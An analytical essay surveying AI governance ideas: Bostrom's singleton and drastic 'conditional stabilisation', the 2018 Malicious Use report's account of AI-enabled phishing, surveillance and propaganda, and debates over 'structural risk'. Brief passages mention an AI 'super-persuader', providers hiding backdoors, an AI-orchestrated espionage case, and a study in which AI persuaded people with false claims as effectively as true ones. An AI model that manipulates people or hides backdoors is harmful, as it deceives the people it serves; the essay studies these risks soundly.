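Bostrom's preference for coordination does not by itself commit him to dictatorship, because a singleton could be either a world government that many people shape together or a regime that a few people have captured. He pointed out that someone could oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton.

Bostrom wanted one mainly because some future technology might make attack much easier than defence. He imagined a case in which anyone could cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remained too expensive. With many independent actors, somebody would probably release it eventually, by accident, as blackmail, in war or out of a wish to destroy the world. In 2019 he developed this reasoning into the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that technological progress will at some point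 make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, revised 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn turned the argument into a standard for judging policies. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with different political theories, rather than defending one theory. For instance, someone who cares a little about equality and someone who cares a lot might both have reason to care about it more.

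One of Bostrom and colleagues' standards was "conditional stabilisation", which requires that someone be able to take drastic measures in time if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination. These measures might mean establishing a singleton, watching the whole world intensively, or suppressing dangerous technology and scientific knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that preparing for this could include preferring development paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use "if necessary".

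Those two words are a weak protection. The actor must have its advantage before anyone knows whether the emergency will come. By the time they know, it may be too strong to overrule, so in practice it would decide for itself whether the condition has been met. A government in that position would also have an interest in deciding that the condition has been met.

Bostrom and colleagues took the danger of concentration seriously. They thought superintelligence made extreme outcomes, such as one nation, organisation or individual owning and controlling everything, more likely than usual, though not necessarily probable. They reasoned that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public, that income would shift from labour to capital, and that whoever built the first superintelligence might be able to determine the entire future.

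They favoured spreading power widely because most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. Both options average one life, but the gamble is much worse. Since nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI, even people who hope to win have a reason to agree in advance to guarantee every individual some power.

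Another of their standards, speed, fits poorly with this one. Bostrom and colleagues expected events to move so fast that governments might need to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements in far less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty. Slow procedures may be fatal in an emergency, but they also give courts, legislatures and voters time to notice a seizure of power and organise against it. The three authors recognised that a rapid transition could create special opportunities to usurp existing power structures. They also worried about a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into consenting to almost anything, which would make consent much weaker evidence that an arrangement is legitimate.

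### Constitutions and promises to share

Dafoe listed divided power, limits on the state and constitutional rights among the safeguards that countries already use, along with elections, independent courts and federalism. He urged researchers to learn from political scientists instead of "trying to reinvent good governance". He wanted an international AI coalition to commit itself constitutionally to a common good and to give the publics and leaders of its member countries ways to check that it was well run.

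It is uncertain how well these safeguards would work on a body with a monopoly on advanced AI. A court can restrain a president because police officers, soldiers and officials will usually obey the court. Dafoe expected autonomous weapons to reduce a ruler's dependence on such people. A global authority would also have no foreign rivals to shelter its opponents, and dissatisfied citizens could not emigrate. Dividing control of the AI systems, for example by requiring several independent bodies to approve their use, might restore part of the check, but Dafoe did not go into this.

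Promises to share wealth address a different part of the problem. Dafoe thought people might agree to them now because they care less about money far in the future, because an extra fortune means little to someone already rich, and because nobody knows who will own the most valuable AI. Bostrom and colleagues also argued from fairness that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk of it destroying humanity, so she should also share the benefits if it goes well.

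They calculated that such generosity could become cheap. In their example, 5 per cent of the world's income would pay for a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone once the world economy had grown to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. An extremely rich state might need to give away only 0.1 per cent of its income to provide everybody in the world with an excellent life. They argued that the most important thing would then be to make sure that the rich gave at least something.

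Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and others later developed a version for companies, the Windfall Clause, in which AI developers promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. Bostrom had already suggested that developers hold shares in one another, so that each would gain from a rival's success. In the race model, both measures would reduce enmity.

These promises distribute money much better than power. Bostrom and colleagues noted in a footnote that a generous future could come about because many actors each keep some influence, or because one extremely powerful actor happens to be generous. The two may be equally good to someone who only wants the poor to be rich, but in the second case people cannot enforce the promise if the ruler changes his mind. Similarly, a company that has become stronger than the courts could break a windfall agreement.

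The most serious objection to the Oxford proposals is that they could make domination seem respectable. A government that wanted to watch everyone or seize the leading AI companies could claim to be stabilising the world and quote, with only slight distortion, scholars who had said that someone might have to do so.

The texts give a reasonable defence of planning for drastic control. They do not recommend giving any particular government or company control of the world. They argue that drastic control might be necessary to prevent extinction, in which case refusing to plan for it would not preserve anyone's freedom. Planning early could also produce a less oppressive arrangement than one that frightened officials improvise during a crisis.

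This defence answers the charge that the authors wanted domination, but it depends on drastic control being limited to real emergencies. Dafoe offered no procedure for deciding when such an emergency had begun, or for making the authority give up its power afterwards.

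## What did the Malicious Use report count as misuse?

Brundage and colleagues counted as misuse the deliberate use of AI to undermine other people's security, whether by criminals, terrorists or governments. This excluded unintended harm and much of the power that companies and states gain lawfully. They considered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that might plausibly exist within five years, by early 2023. This was a much shorter horizon than Bostrom's or Dafoe's.

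The report grew out of the Oxford workshop of February 2017. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from notes of the discussions and further research, then sent it to everyone who had attended and to other specialists. In *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), OpenAI described the report as the outcome of "almost a year of sustained work" with its partners. Brundage and colleagues warned that the participants did not necessarily endorse all the findings. The evidence consisted mostly of expert judgement and demonstrations that researchers had already published.

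### A loose definition

Co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said in the Future of Life Institute's *How to prepare for malicious AI* (2018) that the report focused on "ways in which people could do deliberate harm with AI". The report's formal definition also required an intention to compromise someone's security. But when Brundage and colleagues distinguished their subject from AI safety, they described it as the intentional use of AI to achieve outcomes harmful from the victim's point of view.

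These wordings can lead to different answers. Suppose a police force uses face recognition to follow the members of a separatist party. The officers may believe they are protecting the public, and so not intend to compromise anyone's security. The party's members would still say that the police are harming them on purpose. The Malicious Use report does not settle such cases. It acknowledges that the same surveillance tools can be used to catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens, and that legitimate and illegitimate uses may differ only in degree.

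Misuse in the Malicious Use report need not be illegal, so a government that jails its critics under its own laws can commit it. The report covers only intentional misuse. Brundage and colleagues therefore set aside biased algorithms, which they called an unintentional form of misuse and thought had received more attention than deliberate attacks.

### How AI changes attacks

The report's framework starts from six properties of AI. AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve good and harmful ends. A drone that delivers parcels, for example, may differ little from one that delivers explosives. AI is often efficient and scalable, so once a face-recognition system exists, running it on another thousand cameras costs far less than hiring people to watch them. It can exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go. It can also give attackers anonymity and psychological distance, since someone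 who kills with an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim.

AI methods also spread quickly, because researchers publish so much of their work that others often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Finally, AI systems have weaknesses of their own. Changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign can make an image classifier misidentify it, although a person would still recognise it easily.

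Brundage and colleagues expected these properties to change threats in three ways. One was that existing threats would expand, because more people could carry out attacks, repeat them more often and aim them at more victims. Some attackers might also become more willing if a machine did the watching and killing for them. Military drone operators frequently develop post-traumatic stress even though they are far from the people they kill, because they still have to watch them and pull the trigger.

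The Malicious Use report also predicted new threats. Software could imitate a particular person's voice, or choose a flight path for every drone in a swarm too large for human pilots. An attacker could also turn an AI system against its owner. In the worst case the report described, an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons makes the weapons fire on their own side or on civilians.

The third change was to the typical attack, which would be more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. The first two qualities follow from a change in the cost of attacks.

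### Why more people become worth attacking

In phishing, an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender to trick someone into giving up money or information. In spear phishing, the attacker studies a particular victim and tailors the message to them. Tailored messages work more often than generic ones but take skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between sending generic messages to many people and tailored ones to a few.

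Automation weakens this trade-off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful attack on an ordinary person brings in £500. A generic message costs a tenth of a penny and fools one person in 100,000, so it brings in half a penny on average, a tiny profit. A tailored message fools one person in 20 and brings in £25 on average. If it takes £50 of skilled work, the attacker loses £25 per message and will use it only on people from whom a successful attack would bring in more than £1,000. If software does the same work for 50 pence, the attacker makes £24.50 per message, and it becomes profitable to target anyone from whom a successful attack would bring in more than £10.

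Most people in the example had been safe because attacking them took more effort than it was worth. They lose this protection without having done anything differently, and they are also the least likely to have security staff.

Defenders can restore some protection by making the attack fail more often or cost more. In the example, they would have to cut the success rate from one in 20 to below one in 1,000 to make an attack on the £500 victim unprofitable. AI may help them, as it already helped filter spam. Brundage and colleagues also suggested that companies could keep powerful AI on their own servers and limit how fast customers use it, which would make large-scale attacks less economical.

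### Criminals and terrorists

In the digital scenarios, the attacker is usually a criminal who wants money. In one scenario, large companies and Western governments use neural networks to find flaws in their own software, which makes their systems safer. A year or two later, organised criminals in eastern Europe adopt the same methods and release a program that locks people's phones and laptops until they pay €300. The program mostly fails on fully updated machines, but tens of millions of people pay.

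The Malicious Use report also treated states as attackers. Brundage and colleagues mentioned Russian hackers who had sent tailored messages carrying malicious software to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62 per cent of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. They said such attacks might already have happened, since investigators often cannot tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI system carried out an attack.

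In the physical scenarios, the attacker is more likely to be a terrorist or a lone killer. In the longest, a cleaning robot enters a ministry's car park, follows the ministry's own robots inside and cleans alongside them until it recognises the finance minister, then kills the minister with a bomb. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid in cash, and have no further leads.

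Groups such as the Islamic State were already attacking people with drones flown by human pilots, so the threat did not depend on AI. Brundage and colleagues thought autonomy would let one person do more damage from further away. They expected defences to fall behind for some time, because radar and nets are affordable at an airport or a military base but not on a crowded street. Governments might find robot makers easier to regulate, since one company, DJI, then had about 70 per cent of the world market for consumer drones.

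### Surveillance and persuasion by the state

In the political domain, the most dangerous attacker is often a government acting against its own citizens. Brundage and colleagues defined political security as a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely, and to carry out just policies by legitimate means. They wrote that their concerns were most significant in authoritarian states.

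The economics of surveillance resemble those of phishing. According to the Malicious Use report, many authoritarian regimes could already collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to use it efficiently, because people had to read the messages and watch the recordings. AI could analyse social networks to find the current or likely leaders of an opposition group, and pick out the few video clips that an official ought to see. A regime could then watch people it would once have ignored. The report also briefly suggests that robots might let "highly resourced groups" force unwilling populations to comply, which is close to Dafoe's worry about rulers who no longer need soldiers.

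In one scenario, a man called Avinash, angry about crime and corruption, posts long complaints online. He orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs for the end of a speech. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace and tells him that a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. When Avinash objects, the officer replies that nobody can argue with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Yet if such a system wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand, it will flag about 50,000 harmless people in a country of 50 million, and a government that wants to frighten people out of protesting may not mind those errors.

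Brundage and colleagues also expected governments to use AI for persuasion and censorship. An authoritarian government can filter what its citizens see, order companies to do it, or flood the public with false or distracting material until reliable information becomes hard to find. Even propaganda that convinces nobody may help such a government, because when people stop believing that anyone tells the truth, the official version loses less credibility than its rivals do. Forged video similarly makes it easier for someone caught on a genuine recording to deny it.

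The Malicious Use report noted that national intelligence agencies used automated social media accounts, and that such accounts had apparently been used to try to sway opinion during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 American election. But it described their effect on what people believed as unclear.

Brundage and colleagues designed their defences mainly for democracies. These included tools for detecting forgeries, certificates that show where a video came from, and efforts by social media companies to make it harder to run large numbers of fake accounts. They conceded that stopping authoritarian governments from making full use of AI seemed "an even more daunting challenge". They wrote that better policing with AI might catch criminals and terrorists but would not prevent abuse by such governments.

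### What the scope left out

The report excludes indirect threats to security, such as those that might follow from mass unemployment. It also excludes threats that arise when actors without malicious aims interact, such as competitors cutting back on safety to get ahead, or fast autonomous weapons escalating a conflict beyond anyone's control. Brundage and colleagues called these threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond the scope of the document. Zwetsloot and Dafoe later treated harms of this sort as a separate category.

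A side note in the chapter on political security extends the exclusion to power. It lists "corporate/state control of the technology" among the larger issues the report sets aside, along with the centralisation of data, unequal access and effects on employment. An appendix reports that some people at the February 2017 workshop in Oxford considered the risks from concentrated power to be the biggest threat from AI, so the report's omission of the subject was deliberate.

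There was a reasonable case for limiting the report to deliberate attacks. It already covered hacking, drones and propaganda, and its 26 authors disagreed about much of that. One of them, Dafoe, was drafting an agenda that dealt with AI races and domestic politics. A narrow report could also interest security specialists who might have had little use for a general theory of AI and power.

The drawback of defining misuse by intent is that powerful institutions can do a great deal of harm without meaning to undermine anyone's security. Suppose a parliament lets the police put face recognition in every street because it sincerely wants to catch murderers. Under this definition, that is not misuse. If a later government turns the cameras on its opponents, that is misuse from the first day, but the system is already running and the opponents have little time to organise against it. The best time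 to limit the danger was earlier, when everyone was acting lawfully and in good faith.

The report's treatment of democracies has the same gap. Brundage and colleagues wrote that states like China shape political discussion deliberately, whereas in liberal democracies its shape emerges from a complicated mixture of companies, government and others. They noted that democracies also have the technical means of controlling information, but that these "simply reside in the hands of corporations". Their example was Facebook, which had altered what over half a million users saw in order to change the emotional tone of their posts, with modest results. The discussion is perceptive, but it fits poorly in a report that had set corporate control aside.

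The exclusion matters more because several of the report's remedies would give large institutions more power. Brundage and colleagues expected technology companies to become "technological safe havens of the masses", since they have the data and infrastructure to protect their customers. They recognised that relying on these companies for protection would increase lock-in and concentrate data and power. They also wrote that some countries had "a clear head start" in establishing control mechanisms to protect their citizens, but did not consider what else a government might do with those mechanisms.

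Brundage and colleagues discussed an idea they called central access licensing, in which a company would let customers use an AI system over the internet but keep the code to itself, so that it could forbid harmful uses and cut off offenders. This would shift power from criminals to the company. They acknowledged that the company's insiders might misuse the AI, and that the organisation itself might approve of the misuse or hide a "backdoor" in the system. They asked how customers could tell whether a provider was malicious, but had no answer. Even a provider with no malicious aims could become too powerful for its customers or its government to restrain.

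### Recommendations

The report makes four general recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and avoid measures that obstruct research unless the benefits justify it. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let possible misuse influence what they study, and warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience, such as computer security. More kinds of people, including civil society groups, businesses, ethicists and the general public, should join the discussion.

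Brundage and colleagues then proposed four areas for research. The first was what AI could learn from cybersecurity. They particularly favoured red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. They were also interested in private warnings to developers about flaws, chips that prevent people from copying an AI system, and mathematical proofs that a system behaves as intended, although workshop participants doubted that anyone could produce such proofs for complex AI.

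The Malicious Use report also discussed openness, asking whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, or share them only with trusted organisations. AI companies later developed these ideas into staged release. The report warned that companies might use security as an excuse to protect their commercial interests, and said that anyone who withheld research should explain why publicly.

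The Malicious Use report suggested ethics teaching, professional standards and whistleblower protection under the heading of a culture of responsibility. The last area covered technical and legal measures, including monitoring of computing hardware, better privacy technology, and a "Blade Runner law" that would require AI systems to identify themselves when they talk to people.

Most of this assumes that the government is on the defenders' side. That is fair for ransomware and terrorism, but in the report's political scenarios the government may be the attacker. If the police in Avinash's country followed the first recommendation and worked closely with technical researchers, they might get a better system for predicting protests. Whistleblower protection and privacy technology are more useful to him. With secure multi-party computation, for example, a camera network could look for a wanted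 person without anyone collecting everybody's images, much like the encrypted police searches that Dafoe described. But the method can require many times more computation, and a government that wants to watch everyone has no reason to adopt it.

### The forecasts in early 2023

Brundage and colleagues described their scenarios as illustrations of what might happen and said that some might prove impossible. It would therefore be unfair to fault them because a particular scenario, such as a cleaning robot killing a finance minister, has not occurred. They committed more firmly to their general forecasts. They expected attackers to become significantly more capable within five years if research stayed open, and attempts at malicious use to grow along with the general use of AI.

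Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, described the state of misuse almost exactly when the five years ended. They were not wholly independent of the 2018 report, because they took their definition of misuse from it and both worked at GovAI, whose researchers had helped write it. They called the term "misuse" "undeniably contentious and political", and tried to keep to cases that most people would consider harmful.

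The forecast about repression had held up best. Anderljung and Hazell reported that the Chinese government used face and voice recognition and predictive policing, which had helped it persecute the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They cited a United Nations report that found the persecution might amount to crimes against humanity. The forecast about forged images had also come true, although many of the victims were private individuals whose likenesses appeared in pornography without their consent. The 2018 report had mentioned such videos but presented forgeries of politicians as the greater concern.

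Results in the digital domain were more modest. People had begun to use language models to write malicious software and automate fraud. The software was often unsophisticated, but the models made it much easier for beginners to produce. Anderljung and Hazell still described large-scale spear phishing as something language models could enable, rather than something that had already happened. The text for it was already cheap to generate, however, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo could write 750 words for $0.002.

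Armies might already have used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Libya, but terrorists had apparently not yet done so. The report seems to have been too early on this point, or at least to have put too much weight on small groups compared with states. It also missed an important physical danger, since none of its physical scenarios involved chemistry or biology. By 2023 researchers had shown that drug-discovery algorithms could identify new toxins. The report's general argument that AI would let unskilled people do things that had required skill applies to toxins too, although Anderljung and Hazell pointed out that an attacker would still have to make and distribute the substance.

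The prediction that AI would spread quickly and resist control held up better. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose early versions had a safety filter that users could switch off by deleting a few lines of code. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, partly to hinder surveillance and human rights abuses there. The report had barely considered this kind of action against other states. It had suggested monitoring computing hardware, but had not proposed denying it to a repressive government.

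This evidence supports the general direction of the report's warnings more than their scale. Anderljung and Hazell collected examples rather than counting attacks, so their survey can't show whether misuse had grown faster or slower than AI use overall. A sceptic could reasonably say that, as of early 2023, the worst documented misuse came from a powerful state, the most common kinds were fraud and harassment, and the spectacular attacks had not happened.

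### Espionage and persuasion, 2025–2026

Later evidence makes the digital forecasts look stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic, the AI company now led by the report's co-author Dario Amodei, reported a case of espionage orchestrated by AI. The Malicious Use report forecast this sort of attack in 2018 but could not document one. A single case reported by one company does not show how common such attacks are.

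The forecasts about persuasion have been tested much more carefully. Brundage and colleagues wrote that protecting people from manipulation would probably be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

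| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by about four points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised their donations by about 21 pence, more than three times the increase of about 7 pence that canvassers achieved.

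The AI's advantage came mainly from quantity. It wrote almost 300 words per message within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The 2018 report had described a subtler system that finds the right message and moment for each individual. In these experiments, the AI won through efficiency, one of the report's six properties.

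False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart, which supports the worry about manipulation. But the participants had volunteered for paid conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few propagandists can get that much attention from a voter. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months.

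A single conversation would therefore not keep a population loyal. A government that controls the platforms its citizens use every day could repeat the conversation as often as it liked, but no one has measured how well repetition would work.

Hackenburg and colleagues also considered who would gain influence if such systems became common. Wealthy companies, campaigns and states might get the best ones first, although cheap access could help small charities and activists. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models would argue for, and so bias every contest that depends on them. A company might do this openly, legally and out of conviction. Since it would not intend to compromise anyone's security, its actions would not be misuse under the 2018 definition.

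## What did "structural risk" add to accidents and misuse?

The idea of structural risk gave researchers a way to discuss harm from AI that nobody intended and no malfunction caused. Dafoe had outlined it in 2018 as "AI systemic risks", in one paragraph of his chapter on technical safety. He contrasted it with accident risk, which comes from a particular AI system, and called the systemic view "relatively neglected". Undesired outcomes, some of them very traditional, can emerge from a system of competing and cooperating agents, and new forms of AI can amplify them. His example was an unplanned nuclear war, which could follow if AI shifted the military balance before states had time to develop the understandings, norms and institutions needed to keep the new situation stable.

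The boundary between structural risks and accidents was unclear from the start. Two pages earlier, Dafoe had treated the 2010 "flash crash" as an accident, in which trading algorithms made 20,000 erroneous trades and American financial markets suddenly lost a trillion dollars in value. But the crash, like structural risks, emerged from a system of competing agents. He then listed "emergent risks" among the things that technical safety research should reduce, although these can involve military balances, which few computer scientists study.

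### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe developed the idea less than six months later, in an essay for AI policymakers. They wrote that dividing risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach and had been useful, but that it draws attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policymakers who look only at that step will choose remedies that address it, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and there are earlier points at which someone could intervene.

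They therefore proposed a "structural perspective" to complement those of accidents and misuse. By structure they meant the environment and incentives that surround people's decisions. Social scientists contrast this with agency, the choices of particular people. AI can change structure in ways that pressure even competent, well-intentioned people to do something costly or risky. Structure can also change AI, because competition, careers and weak regulators affect how carefully people build and use it. Anyone assessing a new technology could ask, for example, whether it makes attackers harder to distinguish from defenders, or makes competition look like a contest that only one side can win.

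Zwetsloot and Dafoe told the perspectives apart by imagining one agent behaving differently. In a typical case of misuse, changing a malicious person's motives or access would greatly reduce the chance of harm. In a typical accident, a more patient or competent engineer would do the same. From the structural perspective, changing one agent's behavior would leave the risk about the same in many situations. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

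To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose 100 skiers cross a slope, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one does is 99.4 per cent, and keeping one skier at home makes almost no difference. On a gentler slope, where each skier's chance is 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 10 per cent. If only two skiers cross the original slope, the chance is just under 10 per cent, and keeping one at home cuts it to 5 per cent. The result of the test therefore depends on how many people could cause the harm as well as on the slope. This matters for AI because only a few companies and states may be able to build the most powerful systems.

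### Railways, missiles and a brake

The essay's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies relied on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly between full mobilisation and none. On one prominent interpretation, this contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that resulted largely from uncertainty and defensive decisions, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

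If one country's war minister had been more cautious, he would still have known that his neighbours could mobilise while he waited. On that reasoning, the risk would have stayed about the same, so the railways pass the test for structural risk. But a ruler who refused to mobilise at all might have made more difference, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

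Their main AI example, which Dafoe had also given Wiblin and Harris, was that AI could expose a state's hidden nuclear missiles. Even a government with purely defensive aims might then escalate first, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system. The missiles would be just as vulnerable under a calmer leader, so the risk again looks structural.

The answer changes if one imagines a different decision. Suppose only one state can build the tracking system, and it chooses not to. Nobody's missiles become vulnerable, so a change in one agent's behaviour has removed the danger. In practice, the state might build the system anyway because it expects its rivals to catch up, which is a structural problem. But the test doesn't specify whose behaviour to change, or at what point.

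Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a similar pressure in cyber operations. States already have reasons to break into one another's networks before a crisis, and those reasons would become stronger if AI helped attackers more than defenders.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" uses Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of early 2018 to show how structure affects AI. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

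This case passes the test least convincingly. A manager who insisted on leaving the brake on would have prevented this death, but would have done much less to reduce the number of such deaths across the industry, since engineers at other companies faced similar pressures. The crash was therefore an accident with structural causes, which is roughly how Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated it. They accepted that more and better engineers might have helped, but argued that technical improvements would not be enough unless incentives changed.

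Outside security and safety, Zwetsloot and Dafoe were brief, covering monopoly, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy in one sentence. Dafoe had discussed the first two at more length in his agenda. Monopoly fits the idea of structural risk well, because if one company chose to stay small, a competitor would probably take its customers. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not discuss what a monopolist might do with its power.

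Their remedies also fit war better than monopoly. They wanted historians and social scientists to join the work because these scholars study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. They also called for collective norms and institutions, which would require countries to define the problem in common, agree on where to draw lines, and find ways to monitor and punish violations. The essay cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals can cooperate once they see they share a risk. Nuclear rivals can all gain from avoiding war, but a monopolist may lose by giving up its monopoly.

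### A perspective or a category?

Other writers turned the perspective into a third category of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for instance, lists accident, misuse and structural risks together as risks that organisations need to manage, and cites the 2019 essay for structural risks.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argued that structure was mainly a way of looking at any risk. If a laboratory publishes a language model to improve its reputation and propagandists then use the model to spread falsehoods, the misuse has a structural cause. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how far improving incentives would reduce a particular risk.

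They still found two overlapping groups useful. The first covers AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second covers dangers that are not really "AI risks" but that AI makes worse, including nuclear war and monopoly. They suggested that AI could encourage monopoly by making it easier to coordinate work within a large company. Clarke later commented that the concept mostly introduced a confusing abstraction. He thought things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

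The AI researcher David Krueger attacked the original division more harshly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argued that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He expected people to be somewhat selfish and to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change.

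Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under Krueger's post that the words can have the opposite effect. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, he wrote, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural" often described reality better. He worried that talk of accidents would lead people to ask developers to be more careful while ignoring their incentives not to be.

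Shah's objection is especially important for power, because calling a company's dominance structural could hide the choices behind it. A company may become dominant because markets reward size, but it may also buy its competitors and lobby against regulation. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post pointed to a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance that someone should have known about) to accident. A company that keeps growing for profit, knowing that its growth will leave nobody able to restrain it, would fit oblique intent fairly well.

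Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tried to turn the perspective into a fuller framework. He distinguished three sources of structural risk:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are conditions that already exist, such as the custom of publishing AI models openly, which can put dangerous ones in more hands.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** begin with the technology, as when social media algorithms gradually change what people want and believe.
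- **Deleterious feedback loops** occur when each response makes the original problem worse. China removed barriers between civilian and military research, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. This encouraged a black market and China's own chip industry, and deepened the distrust.

Kilian named trust, power and incentives as the forces behind all three, and traced them from the individual to the global level. Power is much more prominent in his account than in the 2019 essay. For example, he argued that an urgent race makes governments depend on the few companies with leading products, which he called "a subtle form of state capture".

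The framework is less successful at sorting risks. Kilian admitted that deciding which cause came first was something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and wrote that all structural risks involve feedback loops. His examples of risks that begin with the technology include using AI to design a bioweapon, which most people would call misuse. If nearly every danger is structural, the label does little to help researchers decide what to study.

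### The concept in 2025 and 2026

The original test was best preserved at Google DeepMind, where Dafoe had gone to work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, divides severe harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls.

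Shah and colleagues defined structural risks but left them out of scope. They reasoned that these risks often need separate solutions, and that AI developers can do relatively little about problems that require new norms or institutions. They added that some of their technical work would still help. For example, if developers can train AI to follow almost any specification, governments can regulate it with rules that nobody could write out precisely in code.

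There was also little evidence of structural risk to study. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 tools that AI agents can use, describes structural risks as arising when imperfect AI agents replace human operators on a large scale. It calls these risks mostly theoretical and not yet realised.

In the main international assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used Dafoe's older word, "systemic", with a different meaning. They sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defined systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. They also warned that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

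In 2018 and 2019, the idea of structural risk did not require widespread deployment. A single military system that finds submarines could upset nuclear deterrence even if no one else used it. A small group could also gain power because it alone has the best AI. Under the new definition, that danger would not be systemic.

In their chapter on systemic risks, Bengio and colleagues covered labour markets and human autonomy. They gave power concentration no section of its own, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, listed it in his foreword among the wider impacts under review. They had narrowed their scope since the previous year to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which may partly explain the omission. Dafoe and Brundage were among the informal reviewers.

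### Where does power concentration belong?

A gradual drift towards oligopoly, which looks like a structural risk, can lead to a deliberate seizure of power, which looks like misuse. For example, a company might win most of the market by selling the best AI, until the government depends on it for tax collection, policing and defence. Years later, its chief executive could use those systems to take over the state. Someone studying misuse would focus on the executive, while someone studying structure would focus on the government's dependence. Stopping the executive would prevent this seizure, but his successor would have the same opportunity.

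This example is harder to classify under Google DeepMind's definitions. Shah and colleagues defined misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. If the developer uses the system to seize power, the system is doing what its developer wants, so this is neither misuse nor misalignment. The system has not made a mistake either. And since a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented the seizure, it is not a structural risk. A rogue employee who acted against the company's wishes would count as a misuser, but a seizure by the developer fits none of the four areas. This gap is consistent with Shah and colleagues' warning that their areas were not exhaustive.

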